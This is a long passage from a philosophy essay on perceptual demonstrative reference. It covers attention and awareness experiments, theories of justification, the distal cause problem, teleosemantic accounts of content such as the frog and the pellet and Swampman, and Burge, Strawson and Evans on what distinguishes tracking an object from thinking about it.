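Campbell has a good reply to the argument from timing. The recordings suggest that attention and concepts begin to affect vision at about the same time, but not that attention needs concepts to find its object. Attending to the grey thing may be what allows the woman to apply concepts to it. In experiments by Steven Yantis and colleagues, a new object that suddenly appeared in a display drew people's attention even when the experimenters had controlled for changes in brightness, colour and movement. Nogueira de Carvalho cites this result against Campbell,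 because it suggests that vision represents objects before attention reaches them. But the result also fits Campbell's reply, because the object seems to attract attention without the viewer using a concept to look for it. The theory that combines Raftopoulos and Müller's two papers, in which segmentation supplies the candidates and attention selects one, needs attention to work this way.

Campbell could add that his theory is about what the thinker knows. At the dinner table, your visual system has marked off every guest, but you still don't know which woman is being discussed. Nogueira de Carvalho also argues that the representations produced by segmentation are too unstable and short-lived to refer to anything without attention, and therefore proposes a hybrid of the two. Joseph Levine had already suggested another combination, in which a mental "this" points to a representation of the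 one object the person is attending to, and that representation selects one of several visual indexes. The index determines what "this" refers to, but the person cannot think about the object until she attends to it. The evidence for a fixed set of indexes is weak, but object files could play the same role as the indexes.

These replies give attention an important role, but Campbell would have to give up the idea, taken from feature integration theory, that attention puts objects together in the first place. The replies also don't show that the attention must be conscious, unless attending to something always involves being conscious of it.

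### Attending to what one cannot see

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) tested that assumption in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*. They asked a blindsight patient known as GY to judge the orientation of things in the blind part of his visual field. He answered faster, and no less accurately, when a cue had directed him to the right place. Faster responses to a cued place are the usual sign that someone is attending to it, but GY was not aware of the things he was judging.

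Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, in *Attended but unseen* (2008), found a similar effect in four people with normal sight. On the crucial trials, an arrow pointed to one of two positions, one above the other. A red disc and a green disc then appeared briefly in those positions, and two rings of a single colour masked them. People had to name the colour of the rings. All four answered faster when the arrow had pointed to the disc that matched the rings, so attention had increased the influence of a disc they could not see. Afterwards, each person looked at 1,400 pairs of displays and tried to say which display in each pair contained discs. None did better than chance.

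Mole (2014), in *Attention to Unseen Objects*, points out that GY may have been attending to a place and not to the object in it. A person can attend to a region without attending to a mark in it, for example when the mark falls wholly within the blind spot of their eye. The same doubt applies to the masked discs.

Norman, Heywood and Kentridge, in *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness* (2013), dealt with this problem by adapting Egly, Driver and Rafal's experiment with rectangles. Ten people looked at a grid of small striped patches. Two rectangular groups of patches had their stripes at right angles to the stripes in the background. Every 30 milliseconds, all the patches switched between vertical and horizontal, which made the rectangles invisible. A white disc then appeared for 160 milliseconds as a cue, followed at once by a red or green disc, whose colour people had to report. Their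 average response times were:

- 456.7 milliseconds if the coloured disc appeared where the cue had been;
- 482.9 milliseconds if it appeared elsewhere in the same rectangle;
- 488.8 milliseconds if it appeared at the same distance from the cue but in the other rectangle.

The last two differ by only about six milliseconds, but Norman and colleagues note that visible rectangles often produce effects of this size. They then showed people what the rectangles looked like and gave them 384 more trials, half of them without rectangles. People could not tell which trials had rectangles. Their average sensitivity was 0.01, where zero means no sensitivity. In a further experiment, 20 people could not tell whether the cue and the coloured disc were in the same rectangle, but they still responded faster when both were in the same one.

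Norman and colleagues leave open whether people's attention went to the rectangle itself or spread through the space inside it. Mole thinks that people attended to the rectangle in either case, since its edges determined where their attention went. Later work adds evidence that unconscious information can guide attention. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026) describes three experiments in which people responded faster to a target if it reached the same eye as an earlier cue, though they could not tell which eye that was.

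The rectangle experiment is good evidence that vision can individuate an object, and attention can select it, without the person being aware of it. That helps Raftopoulos and Müller, whose account of individuation does not mention experience. But the participants could not even guess whether the rectangles were there, and none of them seems to have had a thought about them. So this kind of selection is not enough for demonstrative thought. Campbell can accept that, because he requires "experiential highlighting" of the object, not just a change in how the brain processes information.

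But the experiment doesn't show that he is right. The participants lacked both experience of the rectangles and information about them that they could use in thinking, and either lack could explain why they had no thoughts about them. Patients with blindsight present the same difficulty, and they may not entirely lack experience. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) describes eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All of them sometimes reported seeing or sensing something in the blind area, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials.

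Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has access consciousness of things in his blind area without phenomenal consciousness of them. He has no visual experience of these things, but information about them is available to him without prompting, so he can use it to reason, speak and act. In Smithies's version, he also spontaneously forms confident beliefs about them. If he can think "that is moving" about one of them, demonstrative thought does not require phenomenal consciousness.

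### Justified by experience or by reliable attention

Smithies holds that the super-blindsighter cannot have this thought, and gives the following argument:

1. A person has a demonstrative concept of an object only if she has information about it that gives her immediate justification for beliefs about it.
2. Information gives her that justification only if she consciously experiences the object.
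3. So she has a demonstrative concept of an object only if she consciously experiences it.

Justification is immediate if it does not depend on other things the person has reason to believe, such as that her eyes are reliable. The first premise develops Gareth Evans's idea that someone who thinks of an object demonstratively is disposed to let information from it bear directly on her beliefs about it. Smithies adds that this disposition must be rational.

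Smithies supports the second premise with Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant who forms reliable beliefs about where the President is but has no reason to think he has this power. BonJour and Smithies say that these beliefs are no better justified than guesses, because nothing available to the clairvoyant distinguishes the two. Smithies says the same about the super-blindsighter. He may feel sure, but that does not justify his belief. He could learn from experience that he is usually right, but then his justification would depend on his track record and would not be immediate. Smithies concludes that the super-blindsighter can think about things in the blind area only by description.

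In Smithies's view, demonstrative thought about an object requires attention to it, not just experience of it. Someone who experiences an object without noticing it has a justification for beliefs about it that she cannot use. Suppose someone reasons from "that is red" and "that is a T" to "that is a red T". The inference is good only if both thoughts are about the same thing. Experiments by Anne Treisman suggest that distracted people often get this wrong. After glimpsing a green T and a red O, for example, they may report a red T.

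The argument depends on the claim that only what is accessible from a person's own point of view can justify her beliefs. Many philosophers think a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, and on that view the super-blindsighter's beliefs may be justified. Smithies defends the claim by arguing that a justified belief is one that would survive critical reflection. But he also accepts that seeing something can justify the beliefs of three-year-olds, who do not know whether they learned it by seeing it, working it out or being told. He says their experience puts them in a position to know this, though they cannot yet take advantage of it. A critic could say the same of a super-blindsighter who has reliable beliefs about the source of his beliefs. Smithies considers this case and replies that those beliefs, too, are no better than guesses. That reply is unlikely to convince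 anyone who does not already think that experience is essential to justification.

Imogen Dickie also connects reference with justification, but explains the connection through attention that tracks an object reliably. Dickie (2011), in *Visual attention fixes demonstrative reference by eliminating referential luck*, gave an early version of the view. Dickie, in *4. ‘This’*, summarises the account in her book *Fixing Reference* (2016), using the example of someone who looks at a grapefruit and thinks, "That is orange." The explanation runs as follows:

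1. The mind needs to think about things outside itself. Forming a body of "that" beliefs from what attention delivers is a strategy guided by this need, which gives the beliefs a weak kind of justification.
2. If the person is attending to an ordinary material object, beliefs formed in this way reliably match what the object is like.
3. A body of beliefs is about an object if and only if its means of justification converges on that object, so that beliefs justified in this way will match the object unless the thinker is unlucky.
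4. So the "that" beliefs are about the grapefruit.

Dickie herself raises the worry that a need gives someone a practical reason to *form* beliefs, whereas the third step of this argument concerns reasons for thinking the beliefs are true. She believes she can answer this worry.

None of these steps mentions experience. The people who could not see the rectangles had no body of beliefs about them, so Dickie's account correctly implies that they were not thinking about the rectangles. The super-blindsighter does have a body of beliefs about an object. If he forms them by attending to the object, and they reliably match it, he seems to meet all of Dickie's conditions. Her account therefore explains the real cases about as well as Smithies's does, without relying on a disputed claim about what experience contributes to justification.

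Barkasi argues in *The role of experience in demonstrative thought* that visual experience makes information available for the voluntary control of attention, but doubts that experience is indispensable, because the information could become available in another way. Mole separates attention from consciousness altogether and connects attention with agency. On his view, a football team can literally pay more attention to defence in the first half of a match, though the team itself has no experiences.

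Evans held that perceptual information becomes conscious when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. If so, a super-blindsighter who had demonstrative thoughts would be conscious of the objects of those thoughts after all. Smithies objects that this makes consciousness merely a consequence of the role information plays in thought, whereas experience seems to help explain how we can think about things.

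### Awareness in the 2006 paper, and machines

Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) write that consciousness is "obviously required in perceptual demonstratives". They object only to requiring access consciousness, which they think involves concepts, and say that phenomenal awareness could meet the requirement instead. They take the distinction from Lamme, who thinks that phenomenal awareness arises when signals loop back within the visual pathways, and access awareness when the loops also include memory and the cognitive centres.

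This requirement conflicts with Raftopoulos and Müller's claim that individuating an object is enough to fix what a demonstrative refers to. They also say that perception is independent of any form of awareness. Perception could be unconscious even if demonstratives need awareness, but then vision would individuate some objects that we could not refer to as "that". The flickering rectangles appear to be examples. Norman and colleagues suggest that the continual switching disrupted feedback to the primary visual cortex. On Lamme's theory, this would prevent phenomenal awareness as well as reports, yet the visual system still individuated the rectangles. Raftopoulos and Müller must therefore either drop the requirement of awareness or accept that individuation is not enough to fix reference.

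If they still require experience, a machine without it could not have a perceptual demonstrative, however well it tracked the grey thing on the table. Campbell's and Smithies's theories have the same consequence. Dickie's conditions do not rule out such a machine for lacking experience, though it would still have to have something that counted as a body of beliefs and a need to think about things outside itself. This does not settle whether any current system meets such conditions.

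The super-blindsighter is the nearest human counterpart to a machine that has no experience, but he is conscious of much else and may owe his concepts partly to that. Even if he can think "that is moving" about something he does not experience, a system that has never experienced anything might not be able to. Lamme's theory would not settle the matter either. If phenomenal awareness consists in looping signals, engineers could give it to a machine by building the right loops. If the loops are only how brains happen to produce awareness, a machine could have them and still experience nothing.

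## Which of its many causes a perceptual state refers to

Many of the theories described so far explain reference partly by a causal link between an object and a perceiver. But a perceptual state always has several causes. Suppose a man sees a rabbit. The side facing him reflects sunlight, which forms a pattern on each of his retinas, and his optic nerves carry signals to his brain. His visual state depends on all of these. Yet if he thinks "that is moving", he is thinking about the rabbit, even though the patterns on his retinas are moving too.

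Part of the difficulty is to explain why, of all the causes in this chain, his state is about something out in the grass (a distal cause) and not the light or the retinal pattern (proximal causes). Philosophers call this the distal cause problem. Even with that explained, we still have to say which thing in the grass the state is about. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also its facing surface and its many parts. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since one is never present without the other.

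### Two routes to one temperature

The best-known attempt to solve the distal cause problem comes from Fred Dretske, who tried to explain content by information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined the content of a signal by the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a version of his definition that does not mention anyone's background knowledge. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if:

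- C obtains;
- P(C | R) = 1, assuming that certain background conditions hold.

If a creature has only one way of detecting rabbits, a state that indicates a rabbit also indicates the retinal pattern through which the creature detects it. The definition therefore gives no reason to say that the state refers to the rabbit rather than the pattern.

Dretske's solution was to add a second causal route, which Raftopoulos and Müller explain with his thermostat example. A strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and the bending controls the furnace. With only this strip, we cannot say whether the thermostat is responding to the room's temperature or to the curve of the strip. The thermostat gains a second route if it also has a column of mercury that raises a float and closes an electrical contact. The curve of the strip belongs to one route and the height of the mercury to the other, but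 both routes lead back to the room's temperature, and Dretske takes the point where the routes meet to be the distal cause.

Robert Brandom objects that the thermostat might instead be responding to a disjunction, "the strip is bent or the mercury is high". The disjunction fits the thermostat's behaviour better than the temperature does, because a match held under the strip affects the furnace even if the room is cold. Adding a third sensor would only make the disjunction longer.

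Dretske raised the difficulty himself in 1986, using the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their surroundings is also downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but only if the magnets indicate the direction of oxygen-free water. If they indicate the local direction of magnetic north, there is no error. Giving the bacteria light sensors as well would not remove the difficulty, since their state might then indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

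Dretske proposed that a creature's states can be about distal things only if it can keep learning new ways to detect them. A walker can learn to find rabbits by their droppings, by a rustle in the hedge or from a farmer's directions, so no fixed list of proximal causes covers everything that might lead him to think a rabbit is near. This is an improvement, but at any given moment the walker responds to only a limited number of signs. Dretske has to rely on the purpose of the learning to explain why the walker's present state is about the rabbit and not about those signs. The proposal also seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

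Vision contains many routes to one object even without such learning. As someone walks round a square table, the shape of its image on their retinas changes, but the table still looks square. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. Burge, in a 2010 book, made constancy necessary and sufficient for perception to represent anything. Peter Schulte has used it to explain why a perceptual state is about a snake and not a snake-shaped pattern on the retina. But Garson argues in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that a core part of Schulte's solution is a restricted version of Dretske's. That part therefore faces the same question about disjunctions, this time of retinal patterns.

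Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, also doubt that constancy is enough. Burge thinks constancy separates how things appear from how they are. Adams and Maher reply that a retinal image is not an appearance, since it does not represent anything. When someone sees a table, the retinal image is as real as the table, only nearer. They give the example of shivering, which has the function of indicating that a mammal's body is too cold, and which can occur when the body is not too cold. Burge does not count shivering as a representation, and Adams and Maher see no reason why responding to something further away should make a state a representation.

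### Inference

Brandom thinks that causal routes fix what a response is about only with the help of reasoning. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" exactly when a person would say it. Both respond reliably to red things, but iron also responds reliably to damp air, by rusting. The person also knows that whatever is red is coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that nothing red all over is green. She can give reasons for her remark and draw conclusions from it. The parrot can do neither, so its squawk means nothing to it.

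This gives an attractive answer to the distal cause problem. If the walker learns that he saw a painted board, he will take back "that's a rabbit", even though a rabbit would have produced the same pattern on his retinas. He will also infer from "that's a rabbit" that the thing he sees has a far side and could run away, and neither is true of the pattern. So the way he reasons with his claim makes it about the rabbit rather than the pattern.

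Brandom also replies to Quine, as Raftopoulos and Müller report, that a term can refer to rabbit parts only if speakers can talk about the parts independently of the whole rabbit and have settled what counts as picking out the same part again. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai. A "yes" suggests that the word means "rabbit", and a "no" that it means "rabbit part". But the expression the linguist translates as "the same" might mean "part of the same animal as", in which case a "yes" would fit both translations. Studying more of the language might expose the mistake, but inference does not settle what the word refers to as quickly as it first seems to.

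Brandom's answer also applies only to creatures that can reason, so it cannot explain what a ten-month-old is tracking when a toy goes behind a screen. Raftopoulos and Müller object that recognising something as the same again need not be a judgement, because we can simply see one thing changing. Brandom would agree that such seeing involves no inference *from* anything, but he denies that a report could have content without a role in inference. So he rejects the demand behind their regress argument, that some reference must come before all concepts.

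### Standards for being an object

John Haugeland accepts that intersecting causal routes help to specify distal objects, but thinks something else is needed to make those objects what we perceive. In a passage that Adams and Maher quote, he distinguishes recognising something from responding to it. We can describe a single response equally well as a response to several things, whereas someone who recognises something recognises one thing in particular. A person can also misrecognise a thing, but a response "is just whatever response it is to whatever is there". Haugeland thinks these differences are connected, because a thing can be what someone recognises only if it determines whether they are right.

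Haugeland says that we hold what we perceive to standards of what a thing can be. A thing must hold together, and its properties must be compatible. If the rabbit seems to pass through a fence post, the walker concludes that he missed something and looks again, rather than accepting this as a fact about rabbits. One pattern of light could pass through another without breaking any standard, so his surprise makes sense only if he takes himself to be seeing a solid thing. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes the skill involved as a "resilient ability to tell" whether things accord with the standards that govern them. Chess players have this skill when they can recognise a bishop and also see that a move is illegal.

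Haugeland thought that other animals share our innate ability to lock on to medium-sized lumps and track them, but do not hold what they perceive to standards of right and wrong. Raftopoulos and Müller object that such standards bring in concepts, and that there is no good reason to exclude animals.

Adams and Maher develop a less demanding version of the idea, on which a state is accurate or inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can change its behaviour in response to its errors. A window that "should be shut" cannot do this, since somebody else has to shut it. Constancy mechanisms cannot do it either. For example, the size of the retinal image often distorts our estimates of size in predictable ways, and the mechanism cannot correct this. A group of animals might be able to, since some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls,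 although Adams and Maher cite reservations about it. If the evidence is sound, creatures without language could be answerable for their mistakes.

### Built-in constraints

Raftopoulos and Müller think that the visual system's built-in assumptions about objects already fill the role that Haugeland assigns to standards. The visual system groups nearby elements, joins aligned edges even if the lighting makes their contrast differ, and assumes that surfaces vary smoothly and bodies move rigidly. A rabbit's parts are adjacent and move together, so the visual system opens one object file for the rabbit instead of one for each part. They conclude that a perceptual demonstrative in the presence of a rabbit refers to the rabbit, and that the eye "does not have to triangulate anything".

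These constraints explain well why people notice rabbits more readily than arbitrary collections of rabbit parts. They also explain why a linguist is likely to guess correctly what "gavagai" means, since the linguist and the speakers have similar visual systems. But they do not yet explain reference. The constraints determine when the visual system opens one file and when it opens several. Whenever it opens one in response to a rabbit, the rabbit's facing surface is also present, and is just as continuous and moves in the same way. Calling the file a file *for the rabbit* therefore assumes what needs to be explained. The constraints also leave open how far along the causal chain the file's referent lies. The visual system forms the file by grouping the effects of light on the retina, and the constraints alone do not make the file about anything beyond those effects.

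The constraints also leave it unclear when the system has made a mistake. Suppose two rabbits huddle so closely that the walker sees them as one animal. If the file refers to whatever the constraints group together, it refers to the pair, and the system has made no mistake. To say that the visual system should have opened two files, we need some account of what it is supposed to do.

### Error and function

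The simplest causal theory of content cannot allow for error. It holds that a mental state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and thinks it is a cat. Because a fox caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents "a cat or a small fox" and that Joan was right. Any apparent mistake would change the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it has the same form as Brandom's objection to the thermostat. A theory needs to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a blow to the head might make someone think of a dog without being part of what the thought is about.

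Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. These theories use a notion of function from biology, where the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because earlier glands did so, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A damaged gland that secretes nothing still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating cats and occur when only a fox is present. Dretske adopted this view in his later work, but the bacteria example shows that appealing to functions is not enough to determine *which* condition a state has the function of indicating.

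Ruth Millikan argues that what a state refers to depends on how the creature uses it. On her theory, one system produces a representation and another consumes it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the usual way on the past occasions that explain why the consumer survived. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means that there is danger at that place and time, even if most slaps are false alarms. This partly answers Burge's objection that a system may serve an animal well by being quick and often wrong, since Millikan's theory allows a state to be useful to have and still be false on a given occasion.

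Karen Neander instead asks what the producing system evolved to respond to. She adds a condition to deal with distance. A perceptual state R represents C, and not a more proximal cause P, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C;
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

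Our ancestors' visual systems responded to patterns of light as a means of responding to the things that reflected it, and not the other way round. Dretske's thermostat lacks this asymmetry, at least until we consider what its maker wanted. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory combines several of these ideas. It requires that a system bring about some outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has stabilised this outcome. The system's internal parts must also correlate with its surroundings or correspond to them in structure. Shea also allows functions that come from design.

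### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. It also snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on the theory. On Millikan's theory, the frog's perceptual state represents frog food, because only food helped its ancestors, so the state is false when a pellet causes it. Neander argues that a frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is, so the state is correct. Her theory still allows for error, for example when brain damage makes a frog snap at an experimenter's hand.

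Both theories allow the frog to represent something outside its eyes. Adams and Maher quote Schulte's summary of experiments in which frogs ignored large, distant objects that produced small spots on the retina, but snapped at small, nearby objects that produced larger spots. So frogs respond mostly to an object's real size, though Adams and Maher add that this size constancy is imperfect.

Paul Pietroski devised a story to show that Millikan's theory can assign the wrong content. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in a kimu means "no snorf here". Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards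 it. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the kimu see red. She offers it only as a theory of perception, and it does not easily account for thoughts about things that cannot cause them, such as tomorrow.

Other philosophers have proposed "small, dark, moving frog food" and "fly" as the content of the frog's state. Bergman argued in 2021 that the content is indeterminate, but only mildly, as vague words are, and that human beliefs need not share the problem. This argument is plausible for frogs but less helpful with "gavagai", because a fox that eats a rabbit also eats all its undetached parts. A theory based on use can explain why the fox's state is not about the rabbit's facing surface, since the surface alone would provide little food. It cannot so easily explain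 why the state is about the rabbit rather than the sum of its parts, or why that distinction should matter to a fox.

Teleosemantics also leaves a gap in explaining demonstrative reference. It is mainly a theory of a representation's *content*, whereas "that" refers to the *target*, the thing the representation is aimed at on this occasion. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The content is "cat", but the target is the paper. The frog's state would be just as true if someone had swapped the fly for an identical one. To explain why a state is about *this* fly, a teleosemantic theory could add that an object file has the function of collecting information from one object over time. It would then be an error for a file to pass from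 one fly to another, and the two huddled rabbits should have had a file each. This would give a reason to count some groupings as mistakes, which the built-in constraints do not.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without the right history has no content. In 1987 Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact replica of him, known as Swampman. Swampman would talk and behave as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would not notice the difference. But nothing selected or designed Swampman's parts, so on the standard teleosemantic theories they have no functions. These theories imply that when Swampman first looks at a rabbit and reaches towards it, he does not see it *as* anything and has no beliefs about it, which many people find incredible.

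Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are unreliable in the way that intuitions about water once were. Water is H2O, so there could not be water without H2O, but in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Likewise, if a representation is by nature something with a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible. David Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world and need not cover every possible world. Bence Nanay stops defining function by history and says that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the creature's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions immediately, but critics have attacked this account of function.

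The comparison with water is fair only if we have independent evidence that history is the hidden nature of representation. The best evidence is that selection explains error and distance better than causation alone. This is a reason to take a history of selection seriously as a source of content, but not to think it is the only source. Swampman could learn from his mistakes within minutes, and on a theory like Shea's, his states could then begin to acquire content.

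A system's state does not refer to a rabbit just because rabbits cause it. The system must also keep responding to the rabbit as the signals reaching its senses or sensors change, and something must make it an error to respond in the same way to a painted board or to confuse one rabbit with another. In an animal, selection, learning or the correction of mistakes could provide this standard, and in a person reasoning could too. A machine would also need such a standard. If the standard exists only in the judgement of the people who read the machine's output, as when someone uses a thermostat to tell the temperature, the machine's state is about the rabbit only for those people.

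## What turns tracking an object into thinking about it

A frog can turn towards one fly among several and snap at it, and we can use a teleosemantic theory to determine when the frog has made a mistake. Still, few people would say the frog thinks "that is moving" about the fly, as the woman in the kitchen does about the grey thing. Philosophers disagree about what the frog lacks. Tyler Burge holds that perception can refer to particular things without help from thought, so on his view the frog lacks only the thought. P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans held that a creature needs much more than the frog has before any of its states is about one particular thing.

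### Size constancy and the amoeba

Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes perception from the mere sensory registration of information. An amoeba's state depends reliably on light, but we can explain what the amoeba does by what strikes its surface. Adding that it got something right or wrong explains nothing more. Burge thinks vision is different, because the same pattern on the retina can have different causes.

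Size shows this clearly. A cup 10 centimetres tall and one metre away takes up about 5.7 degrees of a person's field of view. At two metres it takes up about 2.9 degrees, but it does not seem to have shrunk. A jug 20 centimetres tall at two metres takes up 5.7 degrees, the same as the nearer cup, yet it looks bigger. If *S* is an object's height, *D* its distance and *θ* the angle it takes up, then:

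- *S* = 2*D* × tan(*θ*/2)

An object that spans a visual angle of 5.7 degrees could be 10 centimetres tall at one metre, 20 at two metres, and so on without limit. To settle on one height, the visual system must combine the angle with signs of distance, such as the difference between the two eyes' views. The result is size constancy, and similar mechanisms keep perceived colour and shape constant. The perceiver does not need to know the formula relating angle, distance and height, and her visual system does not need to represent it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge compares the system to the planets, which conform to Kepler's laws without representing them.

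This comparison is central to Burge's case against Strawson and Evans. He accuses them, along with Quine and Davidson, of assuming that an individual can represent the physical world only if she can also represent general conditions for doing so, such as what makes a body the same body over time. Small children and most animals cannot represent such conditions, but they plainly see things. In *Perception* (Burge, 2014), he traces representation back to certain arthropods. Bumblebees have some colour constancy that arises in the retina, almost certainly too early for consciousness to play a part.

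Burge's line is harder to draw for smell. Salmon find their way back to the stream where they hatched partly by its odour, but Burge denies that they perceive it, because no state of their sense of smell fixes both the direction and the distance of anything. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a salmon can pick out the odour of its own stream from a constantly changing mixture, which looks like another sort of constancy. This is a good objection because Burge's definition of constancy does not mention distance.

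Burge may be right about vision, but he does not conclude that bees think. He holds that what perception attributes to things always depends on the present context. Concepts lack this limit, since someone can think that cats are mammals with no cat in sight. On his view, a tracking system already has reference through perception and must add thought of this general kind, which can then use that reference.

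### "Warm here" and "that is warm"

However, constancy may not supply reference to a particular. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz asks whether the content of the frog's visual state changes if someone secretly replaces the fly with another that looks just like it. Schwarz sees good reasons for saying that it does not, and complains that Burge simply stipulates that it does.

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson discusses sentences such as "it is raining" and "there is gold here", which report that a general feature is present at a place without referring to any particular thing. He called such sentences feature-placing. Someone who says "it is warm here", for example, doesn't have to mean any particular warm thing. A lizard that moves to a sunny stretch of wall may need to represent only that it is warm there, since it makes no difference to the lizard whether this is the same warm patch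 as yesterday's.

"Cat" could work in the same way for a child who has learned to say it whenever a cat is around. She would treat two cats and one cat seen twice alike, as more cat. Strawson thought the child begins to think of particular cats only when she can tell the same cat seen again from a different cat. Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds seem to make this distinction when identical toys appear at two separate screens.

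The evidence from those infants also supports part of Burge's criticism. Strawson required a thinker to have general criteria for telling when she has met the same thing again, and ten-month-olds probably don't represent a principle about continuous paths. But Strawson's contrast still holds without that requirement, because a creature can treat something as the same one again, or as another, without being able to say why.

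This suggests a better test for the frog than secretly replacing Fred. People would not notice a secret replacement either, and they can certainly think about particular flies. The better test would give the frog evidence of the change, for example by having one fly vanish and another appear somewhere the first could not have reached. If the frog's behavior never depended on such evidence, we would have no reason to credit it with more than "fly there".

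### Thoughts that recombine

An infant who can tell one toy from two has not thereby thought that either toy is red. Evans held that a thought has parts, because thinking it exercises separate abilities that the thinker can also use elsewhere. To think that the grey thing is moving, the woman uses an ability to think of the grey thing and an ability to think of something as moving. Evans's Generality Constraint follows from this. In the formulation that Clapp and Duhau discuss in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, anyone who can think that *a* is F must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. Evans also says that the thought lies where two series cross:

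- *a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F, …
- *a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H, …

The woman passes this test because she can wonder whether the grey thing is alive and can think that the kettle is moving. An inner state that worked like a beaver's tail slap would fail it, because a beaver can't use the slap to mean that there is food there.

Evans allowed exceptions to the Generality Constraint for combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that our thinking only approaches. Clapp and Duhau point out that it also leaves open what counts as having the ability, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the combinations a thinker must manage. Ordinary people may fail to meet the constraint if we set a high standard on all three, but it becomes trivial if we set a low one on all three.

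Pigeons can represent amounts, but only roughly, so they can tell a few pecks from many but can't tell two similar numbers apart. Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that these states are not conceptual because they fail the constraint. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that pigeons may instead have concepts of imprecise amounts, which could satisfy it. The reply is plausible, but it also shows how easily a defender can keep the claim that a creature has concepts by describing those concepts differently.

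Recombination alone is not enough for thought. Someone could write names and adjectives on cards and shuffle them into every possible pair, but neither the cards nor the pairs would be thoughts. Murez and Recanati compare the object files of vision with the mental files that philosophers use to explain thought, and suggest that files in thought must also be subject to standards of rationality. In an example of Kaplan's, a man looks into a mirror without recognising himself and thinks, "His pants are on fire." He does nothing, which is reasonable given what he believes. Once he realises he is looking at himself, he ought to conclude that his own trousers are burning.

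An object file does not respond to reasons in this way. In the tunnel effect, people who judge that there were two things still see one. This clearly distinguishes tracking from thinking, regardless of how many combinations a creature can manage.

### Knowing which thing it is

Evans thought that nobody could think about an object without knowing which object it was. He called this Russell's Principle. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, lists three ways of meeting it: a person can perceive the object and find out where it is, can recognise it, or can know something that is true of it alone. Evans was opposing what he called the photograph model, on which a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, just as a photograph is of whatever was suitably placed in front of the camera. He agreed that thinking "that" of a perceived thing requires a causal link to it, but he denied that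 the link is enough.

The thinker must also be able to locate the thing, although she need not have done so yet. Someone who hears a beetle gnawing inside a beam can home in on it, and an angler who feels a tug can follow the line to whatever is pulling. Evans held that both can think of the thing as "that". A person watching a footballer on television receives plenty of information about him, but she cannot work out where he is with her ordinary skills. According to Evans, she can think of him only with the help of a description, such as "the person who is causing these pictures".

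Many people will feel that the viewer can think "that man is tired" just as directly as a spectator in the stadium. Evans tried to explain such feelings away. If a visitor tells a receptionist that she wants to register a complaint, the receptionist may answer, "Then you want to see Mr X." The visitor has never heard of Mr X, but we credit her with a desire to see him because seeing him would serve her purpose. Evans argued that we similarly know people aim to think about the source of their information, so we credit them with thoughts about it whether or not they can have them. This explanation works well for a faint memory of someone in a clown suit at a childhood party, but it is less convincing for the footballer, whom the viewer can follow for ninety minutes and tell apart from everyone else on the pitch.

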